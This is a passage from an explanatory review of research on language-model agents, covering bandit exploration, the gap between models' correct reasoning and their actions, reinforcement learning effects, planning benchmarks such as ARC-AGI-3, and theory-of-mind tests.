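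The smallest model also had a different problem, which the researchers call frequency bias. They wrote histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times more, regardless of the reward it had earned. The 2B model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model, which suggests that the bias is a weakness of small models. The researchers attribute it to pretraining, since a model trained to continue text learns that what has just been repeated will probably be repeated again.

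The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models with PPO on their own written reasoning, using the bandit rewards and a penalty for diverging from the starting model. This reduced regret for both models. The 2B model's coverage of the options first fell and then rose, ending 12 points higher than before training. On histories with up to 10 repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the bias remained strong when there were many repetitions. A model trained without written reasoning barely matched one that used written reasoning but had not been fine-tuned.

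Simpler changes often worked better. When a rule made the models try every option once, the untrained 27B model almost matched the bandit algorithm, so it could use the information well but had failed to collect it. A bonus of 1 point for each untried option during training raised the 2B model's coverage from 50% to 70%. Training the 2B model to imitate 32,000 episodes played by the bandit algorithm made it perform about as well as the algorithm. A small language model can evidently explore, but neither pretraining nor a reward for results alone made it do so reliably.

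In tic-tac-toe, training made a much larger difference. The 2B model's average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 (close to losing every game) to 0 (the value of a draw). The model needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to do well.

Greediness also appears in later and larger models. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, on search problems with traps. In one problem, the agent explores a tree with hidden rewards, where some branches start well and then level off, while the best ones start low and keep rising. With 36 queries, GPT-5 without extended reasoning found rewards up to 58% of the maximum. A few lines of code that picked branches at random, favoring promising ones, reached 94%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 75%.

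Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. In a search for the highest point of a hidden curve, GPT-5 mini scored 0.85 without it and 0.61 with it. These figures come from one example of each problem, but 50 more examples of each showed the same overall pattern. The traps in these problems hurt greedy search more than most environments would, so the results show that the weakness exists but not how much it usually lowers performance.

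JafariRaviz and colleagues improved the scores by dividing the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result. They prove that this can't help an optimal searcher in their problems. It probably helped the models because each fresh start gave them a chance to avoid committing early.

Reinforcement learning can also make exploration worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in text environments without a task and measured their coverage, meaning how much they discovered. Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO to complete tasks reduced its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Coverage rose in the Gemma experiments. The rewards may explain the difference, since exploring a bandit raises the return within the same episode, whereas an agent trained on ordinary tasks often earns more by going straight to the goal.

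### Knowing and doing

The Gemma experiments also measured how often a model acts on a correct calculation. The researchers told the 27B model to follow the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each option a score and chooses the highest. A standard version of the score is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices made so far and n is how often the agent has tried this option. Suppose an agent has tried one option 20 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another twice, with an average of 0.4. The scores are 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16 and 0.4 + 1.76 = 2.16, so the agent should choose the second option, about which it knows less.

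The model usually identified the right option but often took the best one it had already tried. It acted on its correct calculations only 21% of the time. The prompt had told it to act on the scores, so it failed to follow its own calculation, whether or not the algorithm was a good one. The study reports that training on rewards narrows this gap between knowing and doing, though it trained only the smaller models.

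*PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B with three options. The model's calculation was right at only 13.7% of steps, and it then chose correctly 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from random choice. Training the model to read research papers more efficiently raised these figures to 16.5% and 50.3%. For a model this small, the calculation was the larger problem.

A model can also have information that it never writes down. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models in grid worlds described in text what they believed about the state of the world. They also used probes, small programs trained to read such information from a network's internal activity. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. These measurements show that the models had the information, but not why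 they failed to use it.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that this gap was the main source of error for every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. Some models failed to combine facts they had read correctly, others followed irrelevant cues, and others chose the wrong next sub-goal. One fast model, which picks actions without writing any text, read the state of a simulated household almost perfectly but lacked a plan. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, while telling it more facts did not have this effect.

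*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests the newest models in this group. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks, in 50 versions of the game. Six hidden factors, such as congestion at the port or a failing supplier, affected the business. Every week the model received noisy reports, wrote down its estimate of what was happening and placed an order. Sea freight cost $4 per unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

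Deb and Krishnan scored each model on a scale set by two reference policies. A score of 0 means the model did as well as a simple rule that ignores the reports, and a score of 1 means it matched a program that sees the same reports, calculates the exact probability of each hidden state and simulates about 200 possible futures before ordering.

All four models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two did worse than the rule that ignored the reports. In the games with long-lasting problems, each model ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks it had diagnosed correctly. The two lowest scorers ran out least often in those weeks, but they apparently spent more on protection than it was worth.

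But a model that knows the port is congested must still work out how much to order. That is a hard planning problem, and some of the gap in the stock game may come from a lack of skill at solving it. The reference program also has the true probabilities of the simulated world, which the models receive only as a description in words. This advantage could explain a score below 1, but not one below 0. In the bandit test, a wrong choice is a clear failure to act on knowledge, because the scores determine the right action.

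Models from 2026 therefore still show a gap between making correct statements and acting well, at least in this broader form. The clearest evidence for the narrower failure, in which a model works out the right choice and then makes a different one, comes from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, which are much older and smaller.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

The dispute over whether training creates new abilities depends on how ability is measured. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that earlier research on problems with a single written answer mostly found that training made existing solutions more likely, although some later work found new solutions after longer training. Training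 can change more in an agent that acts over many turns, because the result of each action affects what the agent can do next.

Zhai and colleagues also tested their search agent on questions that need two independent searches. After training, the agent solved five problems it had failed before and failed one it had solved before, the same split as on the dependent searches described earlier. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. For the two sets together, the split is ten to two and the figure is about 4%, so there is some evidence of a real but small gain.

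Zhai and colleagues also trained the starting model to imitate worked examples of the same 200 training problems. On the dependent searches, it then solved 73 of the 100 test questions, compared with 77 before training and 81 after reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model gained from trying things out, not just from seeing the problems. The quality of the examples, which they built from annotations, may also have mattered. Their analysis of the agent trained with reinforcement learning suggests something closer to sharpening, since the agent mostly favours strategies that the starting model already had and improves by making better use of what it finds.

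Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared its individual steps with those of the starting model in identical situations. In FrozenLake, a grid game in which the best move can be computed, the trained model's moves were better in only 42.8% of situations. In a programming task, its steps were better in 46.8%. After a deliberate mistake, however, the trained model did better in 65.7% of situations in FrozenLake and 67.3% in the programming task. When both models continued from such a mistake in FrozenLake, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the starting model 38.6%.

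This may explain how training can seem to add an ability without adding any new kind of move. Suppose a task requires an agent to recover from five mistakes. If it recovers from each with probability 0.3, it completes the task about once in 400 attempts, and 64 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the probability to 0.6, it succeeds about once in 13, and 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. By the usual test, the task has gone from unsolvable to solvable, although the starting model could already make each recovery some of the time.

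Zhu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In a set of computer tasks, the starting model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained model's individual actions than to its own, yet whole successful episodes were far more probable under the trained model. For an experimenter with a limited number of attempts, such a change is as useful as a new ability, but it gives no reason to expect that training will find an action the starting model almost never takes.

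Gains of this kind also depend on having enough turns to recover from mistakes. With a full 70 turns in FrozenLake, the trained model solved 72.4% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 61.6% for the starting model. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 28.7% and the starting model 30.3%. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns remained, it solved 37.6% with the short limit and 73.5% with the full one. The weakness under short limits thus came from the training conditions. An agent trained only on long episodes may do no better than its starting model in a game where a bad move cannot be undone.

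## Planning and rule discovery in unfamiliar environments

An agent plans when it chooses an action by predicting its later effects. Suppose an agent at a junction has a map that shows which of two distant exits is locked. If the experimenter moves the lock to the other exit on the map, the junction looks the same, but an agent that plans will change its first move. The stock game in the previous section required planning in this sense because goods ordered by sea arrived three weeks later.

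A language model can plan inside its own reasoning by working through several moves and their results before it answers. A separate program can also do the planning by querying the model for promising moves or likely outcomes, building a tree of possible futures from the answers, and picking the move that leads to the best one. Or the model may recall a solution from its training text without predicting anything. The winning move looks the same in all three cases, so researchers rule out recall by renaming the parts of a known puzzle or inventing a new one.

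### Renamed puzzles and familiar games

PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, includes Blocksworld puzzles, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Blocksworld is a textbook example, so training text contains many worked solutions. PlanBench therefore also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but calls picking up a block "attack" and unstacking one "feast". A conventional planning program does equally well on both because it uses only the logical structure. GPT-4, given one worked example, solved about 34% of the ordinary problems and 4% of the disguised ones.

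Some of that drop could come from confusion, as with the mislabelled fields in the bandit experiments of Austin and colleagues. Random strings are a cleaner disguise because they have no misleading meanings. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems, 53% with the misleading words and 37% with random strings, so misleading meanings can't be the whole explanation. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguised names still lowered its score, but by less than in earlier studies.

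The BALROG benchmark (Paglieri et al., 2024) tests models on six games already used as reinforcement learning environments. They range from BabyAI to NetHack, a dungeon game that can last tens of thousands of moves. A model's score is its average progress through the games. At release, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 32%, and no model passed 2% in NetHack. The best score had risen to about 43% by mid-2025, when models were still far weaker than those of late 2026.

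The web has plenty of advice on NetHack, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the models' low scores. Models that correctly said, when asked, that rotten food is dangerous still ate it during play. A high score would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the same advice.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of new games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed to make recall useless. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. It sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It must work out what these actions do and what counts as winning by experimenting.

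Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only that players understand basics such as solid objects, simple geometry and gravity. Random play should solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers allowed some first levels to be easier.

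There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden ones to test commercial models. Hidden games matter because even an unfamiliar-looking puzzle can resemble the training data. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier benchmark of static grid puzzles, the model had evidently seen puzzles of that kind before, since its reasoning used the correct colour for each number code although the prompt never mentioned the colours.

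*Memento 3* (2026) describes a game level as a deterministic reinforcement learning environment that the agent may see only in part. In the last level of one game, fog hides everything outside the player's surroundings. Because the rules are deterministic, a single observation can eliminate a hypothesis. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that clicking a block moves it, 0.3 to the hypothesis that it rotates the block, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it swaps two blocks. The agent clicks, and the block stays where it is. This rules out the first hypothesis. The other two keep their odds of 3 to 1, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25.

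Some of the games contain guards and patrols, but none has another player who learns. They differ in this way from OpenSocialJax, where agents must discover hidden rules in a social dilemma, and from calendar tasks in which a good plan depends on another person's beliefs.

### How the score counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the score for a completed level as

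level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the human number of actions and a is the agent's. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. (The benchmark's own paper prints the cap inside the square, but the maximum of 115% that it states for a level fits the version here.)

The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose an agent finishes the first three of five levels, matching the human on the first and third but taking twice as many actions on the second. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15 = 30%, compared with a maximum of 6/15 = 40% for completing those levels. An agent that finishes only the first level, with twice as many actions as the human, scores 1.7%. A result below 1% across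 the benchmark can therefore include some completed levels.

Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for an hour, or try 10,000 moves in a simulation it has written itself, without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how much experience in the game an agent needs, and it heavily rewards planning.

The human figure h is the median among players who completed the level, rounded towards the slower player when two are in the middle. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The common claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. A typical person would not solve them all.

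### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the hidden games, 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. From September on, many models have two scores, one on a standard setup used for every developer and one on a setup adapted to the developer's own software.

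| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 scores 79% on the standard setup according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and 81.2% according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Either score puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. This is probably an adapted score, because the list's figures for the other three models match their adapted scores.

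In the standard setup, a short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win. The program keeps the model's visible reply for the next turn but discards its hidden reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer, so the model has to write anything it needs later in the visible reply. OpenAI objected to this in the summer. The Decoder reported that OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two extra settings and claimed a higher score than Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that official scores use a common approach so that comparisons are fair.

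According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted setup for GPT-6 Astra uses the same two kinds of setting. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. The other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using earlier work. Both concern memory and contain no advice about the games. ARC Prize's testing policy also rules out tools such as code execution unless ARC Prize declares them, although the benchmark's paper concedes that a developer could run tools out of sight behind its own interface.

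Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. On the standard setup, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it never fell below 96.7%, the score with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting switches off hidden reasoning, there was little of it to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from a better record of the game so far. On the standard setup, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort. One guess that fits the scores is that, without hidden reasoning, it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the program carries over.

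For judging whether a model can discover rules and plan with them, Astra's adapted score seems more informative than its standard score, because human players also remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next. The standard setup also tests whether a model can decide what to write down for itself, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do.

With the adapted setup and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually needs about as few actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. But the computation for the run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human participant received about $13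 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The model and its harness

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the code around the model that builds its prompts, stores its memory and runs its tools. A benchmark score measures the model and harness together.

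Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, show how much a harness can raise a model's score. Their harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything observed so far and then search for a solution inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% on its own. The comparison slightly overstates the harness's effect, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning effort to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. But the replays can hardly explain a difference of 82 points, and the model's weights were the same throughout.

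A high score on public games can also come from recall. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves. A harness can reflect its designers' knowledge more subtly, because they may choose tools and instructions that suit the games they have seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of this with a harness from Duke University, which lets the model run Python code to search its record of the game. The researchers built the harness using three public games and had no access to the others. In a variant of one unseen game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the score was 0% with or without it.

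ARC Prize concludes from the first of these games that models can perceive the grid well enough and that the difficulty lies elsewhere, but the evidence doesn't quite support this because the harness let the model examine the grid with code. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five without being told the rules. The same model had scored 0.4% on ARC Prize's hidden games. The text versions could not reproduce all the spatial logic, and finishing a level is easier than finishing it efficiently. Even so, some of the failure at launch probably came from difficulty with images and spatial reasoning. *DiG-bench* also runs games with the rules supplied, which is a good way to separate rule discovery from planning, because a model that knows the rules and still fails has a problem with planning or execution.

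Before the launch, agents with little prior knowledge did comparatively well. A small image-processing network won a preview competition in 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned by reinforcement which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, at 6.71%, built a map of the states it had visited. Both relied on exploring as widely as possible to come across a solution, a strategy that the official score now penalises.

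By December 2026, even an open model on a single graphics card could do much better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. The agent tests its guesses with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its weights were not trained on the test games, so it learns about each game entirely in context. One submission switched after six hours to weights from earlier reinforcement learning, but Frieder attributes the results to many design choices together. A score like this shows that the system can find the rules of a new game and win, but measuring how much the model's knowledge, its search and its harness each contribute takes further runs with one part removed.

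### Are written plans evidence of planning?

Astra's notes look like plans. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. On the standard setup, such notes must affect play to some extent, because they are most of what the model remembers. On the adapted setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning, so a note may leave out part of the plan or justify a move the model chose for another reason.

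A model's written reasoning can be misleading about whether it is planning. The Gemma model in the bandit experiments often calculated the right choice and then made a different one, so a model may not follow a correct plan it has written. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", so a model may also plan without writing lengthy reasoning. A better test is to edit the written plan, for example by reversing two steps, and see whether the model's next moves change to match.

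Programs are stronger evidence because anyone can run them. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. Another script compared the predicted game state with the actual one. If the agent follows a route that a program found by predicting positions the agent has not yet seen, then predicted consequences are determining its actions. But the search takes place in the code, so this is evidence about the model with its tools, and weaker evidence about what the network can do alone. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he feels vindicated that Astra builds them but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

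## Tests of theory of mind, from story questions to action

A model can win the games in the previous section without working out what anyone believes, but other people's beliefs matter in bargaining, teamwork and social dilemmas. Since the 1980s, psychologists have used short stories to test how well children understand what other people believe. Researchers first gave language models the same stories, while later tests require the model to act.

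### The false-belief story

In the Sally-Anne story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child hearing the story has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved it. A child who doesn't consider what Sally believes says the box. In a second kind of story, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn, and the child has to say what somebody who has only read the label thinks is inside.

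*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that a version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70% of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Nobody had trained the model for this, and Kosinski suggested that the ability was a by-product of learning to predict text, which is full of characters who know different things.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions of the stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was made of transparent plastic, the model still gave a probability of 95% that Sam believes it is full of chocolate. In another version, where Sam couldn't read the label, it gave 98%. In a different story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model gave a probability of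 99% that Mark himself thinks the cat is in the basket. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn over chocolate in the transparent-bag version, by 58% to 36%.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a program gets 100 small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks.

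The criticism still led to a harder test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) added three control stories to each task in which the character's belief is true, for example because the character has looked inside the bag. Each task also included reversed versions of all four stories, with popcorn and chocolate swapped, for example. With two questions per story, a model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve a task. Two models of the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Under this strict scoring, a model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, independently, would solve only 19% of the tasks.

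Ullman's alterations don't all test the same thing either. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story one step at a time and found that models often missed the common-sense point that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. People also fail some of the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave them to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. A model's failure on an alteration is therefore poor evidence that it lacks theory of mind, unless people reliably pass that alteration.

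### Contamination and shortcuts

The Sally and Anne story appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recall the answer from its training text, a problem known as contamination. Kosinski wrote new stories to avoid this, as did Strachan and colleagues. In Strachan's study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all scored close to 100% on both old and new false-belief stories, so they weren't just repeating answers from particular texts.

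A model can still pass a test with new names and objects by using a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the right answer without the ability being tested. For example, the rule "people look where the object was first" solves every standard Sally-Anne story, whatever its wording. This rule would produce GPT-3.5's answer about Mark and the cat.

Strachan and colleagues found that a shortcut can even make a weak model look better than people. Their tests, which 1,907 people took in all, included stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has bought them, and the reader must say whether Lisa knew they were new. Llama 2 beat the human participants on these questions, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to attribute ignorance whatever the story. GPT-4 scored below people because it usually answered that the story didn't give enough information.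 It got every question right when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know, so its low score reflected caution about committing to an answer rather than faulty inference.

Looking inside a model is a more direct way to find out how it answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used a story in which Alice misses an object being moved and a matching story in which she sees it. They copied the output of one head from the first story into the second and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

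One group of attention heads, in the middle layers, tracks whether Alice's belief still matches the world, and a second group, in later layers, retrieves the old or the new location accordingly. The first group does much the same for a photograph taken before the object moved, and for a Python variable that holds an old copy of a list. When Sahin and colleagues extracted the "out of date" signal from photograph stories and added it to belief stories, it shifted the answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. The transfer to Python code was weaker.

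This counts against plain memorisation, because a Python program doesn't contain the Sally-Anne story. It also suggests that a model can pass the false-belief test by noticing that a record is out of date, which requires much less than understanding people. In humans, by contrast, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs.

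### Predicting a player and playing well against it

All of these tests measure answers to questions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a model that has to deal with others, because one cannot assume that a model uses its own predictions when it acts. They define literal theory of mind by a prediction loss:

literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

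Here a₁ to a_T are the other agent's actions over T rounds, and â₁ to â_T are the predicted actions. The function φ can summarise actions as something more abstract, such as a goal or a belief, and D measures the distance between the results for the actual and predicted actions. In the experiments, φ leaves the actions unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

Functional theory of mind is defined by regret:

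functional regret = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

In round t, the agent earns r_t, and r*_t is what the best possible policy against this particular partner would have earned.

Suppose an agent plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, scoring 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the agent predicts "rock" every round, its prediction loss is zero. But if it picks its own moves at random, it wins, ties and loses equally often and averages 0 points per round. Always playing paper would earn 1 point per round, so the agent's regret is 1 per round, or 100 over 100 rounds.

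Some researchers would defend random play because it is the Nash equilibrium of this game, so no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that this strategy guards against the worst possible opponent, but language models mostly deal with people and imperfect programs, so their opponents' actual habits matter more.

The example is close to the observed results. Language models played 100 rounds against opponents that always made the same move, and were compared with a simple learning program that starts with no knowledge and stores its experience in a lookup table. The last column of the table shows the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's predictions.

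| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted almost perfectly but played at about chance level. Its predictions aren't very impressive, because after a long run of "rock" the model only had to continue the repetition. The instruction-tuned version predicted a little worse (92.1%) and played a little better (0.86).

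Mixtral did no better when the prompt included its own prediction of the opponent's move. Llama 3 70B still lost 0.24 points per round when the prompt stated the opponent's actual next move, and 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. No prediction was necessary in these conditions, so the failure lay in choosing a reply, much like the bandit player that worked out the right option and then took another. (Hypothetical Minds, an agent covered in the next section, makes more elaborate use of predictions about other players.)

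DeepSeek-R1 distilled, a model trained to reason before answering, showed the reverse pattern: it played well but predicted poorly. However, its figures come from a separate run that used the game's usual action names. Its results varied widely against partners that responded to its moves. It had almost no regret in a coordination game but lost 4.79 points per round against a tit-for-tat partner in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 0.25 for the table-based learner.

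Regret is also a debatable measure in the prisoner's dilemma. The best response to a partner who always cooperates is to defect, so a model that returns the partner's cooperation has high regret even if it understands the partner perfectly. This is one reason to give more weight to the results from rock, paper, scissors, where nobody has a motive to be generous. The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, and their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

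### Beliefs and plans in the same task

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, tested newer models on tasks in which a program can check both the beliefs and the plan. They measured five targets:

- World: what is actually the case, such as where a cup is now.
- Access: what each person has seen or heard about the cup.
- Belief: where each person now thinks the cup is, which may be wrong or simply "unknown".
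- Decision: what someone should do, given that belief.
- Execution: what happens when the people in the simulation carry out the plan.

The researchers tested each of these targets in a separate request, except for a few requests that combined two, so a mistake about someone's beliefs could not automatically make the plan wrong.

One set of tasks takes place in simulated houses, where people have to find objects and put them in the right places. The program records what each person sees and which messages they receive. Each person's belief lasts until they get new evidence, and someone who doesn't find an object where they expected it no longer knows where it is. The researchers chose 218 moments from 43 household set-ups for questions about the first four targets. They then had the model direct the people by assigning jobs, passing messages or sending someone to explore.

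The other set is about calendars. Suppose A, B and C want to meet at the earliest hour when all of them are free, and everyone starts out free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B then becomes busy at 14:00 and C at 15:00, and each of them tells only A. The model has to say which hour each person should propose. The correct answers are 16:00 for A, 15:00 for B and 14:00 for C. Only A's proposal would work, but all three are correct given what each person knows. The 90 tasks in the set are harder than this example, with five people, 16 time slots, five meetings and a penalty for moving existing commitments. A plan counts as correct only if it has the lowest possible penalty according to that person's information.

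Yin and colleagues ran three Qwen3.5 models with thinking mode off, and Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning set to "medium". The percentages below come from requests that gave the model the whole story and no further help.

| Model | Household beliefs | Household tasks completed | Calendar beliefs | Cheapest calendar plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
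| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 | 55.0 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4 | 92.5 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 81.0 |

The two calendar columns cover slightly different stories. On the 91 stories that allow a direct comparison, Claude got all 455 sets of beliefs right but produced the optimal plan in only 309 cases (67.9%). Gemini had almost no such gap. Qwen3.5-9B did better on plans than on beliefs, with 227 correct plans and only 66 correct sets of beliefs. This can happen because a set of beliefs counts as correct only if all 80 calendar entries are right, whereas a plan may depend on just a few of them.

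Claude scored perfectly on calendar beliefs but did worse on the houses, where it was right about 91% of the beliefs that matched reality, 64% of the outdated ones and 48% of those that should have been "unknown". It tended to make mistakes where a person knew less than the reader of the story. Gemini got 94% of the outdated beliefs and all of the unknown ones right.

Acting also changes what people know. In one experiment, a person carried an object along a route, and the model then had to list everyone's beliefs. Gemini got the whole list right every time. Claude did so in 71% of cases when it had picked the route itself but never when the researchers supplied one, although every delivery succeeded in both conditions.

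The reasoning settings make it hard to say why the models performed differently. "Medium" reasoning may not use the same amount of computation at all three companies, and the Qwen models had no hidden reasoning. They could still write out calculations in their answers, and the largest Qwen model planned better than Claude. Each model also ran each task only once, so small differences mean little.

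### Separating theory of mind from planning

A model can fail a functional test because it is bad at scheduling, even if it understands perfectly what everyone believes. This objection applies strongly to the calendar results. Yin and colleagues found that a planner that ignored beliefs and used everyone's true calendars would still find a correct plan in 466 of 485 cases (96.1%). Claude failed in 151 of those 485 cases, and the belief-blind plan would have been correct in 142 of the 151. Most of Claude's failures therefore seem to be failures to find the cheapest schedule.

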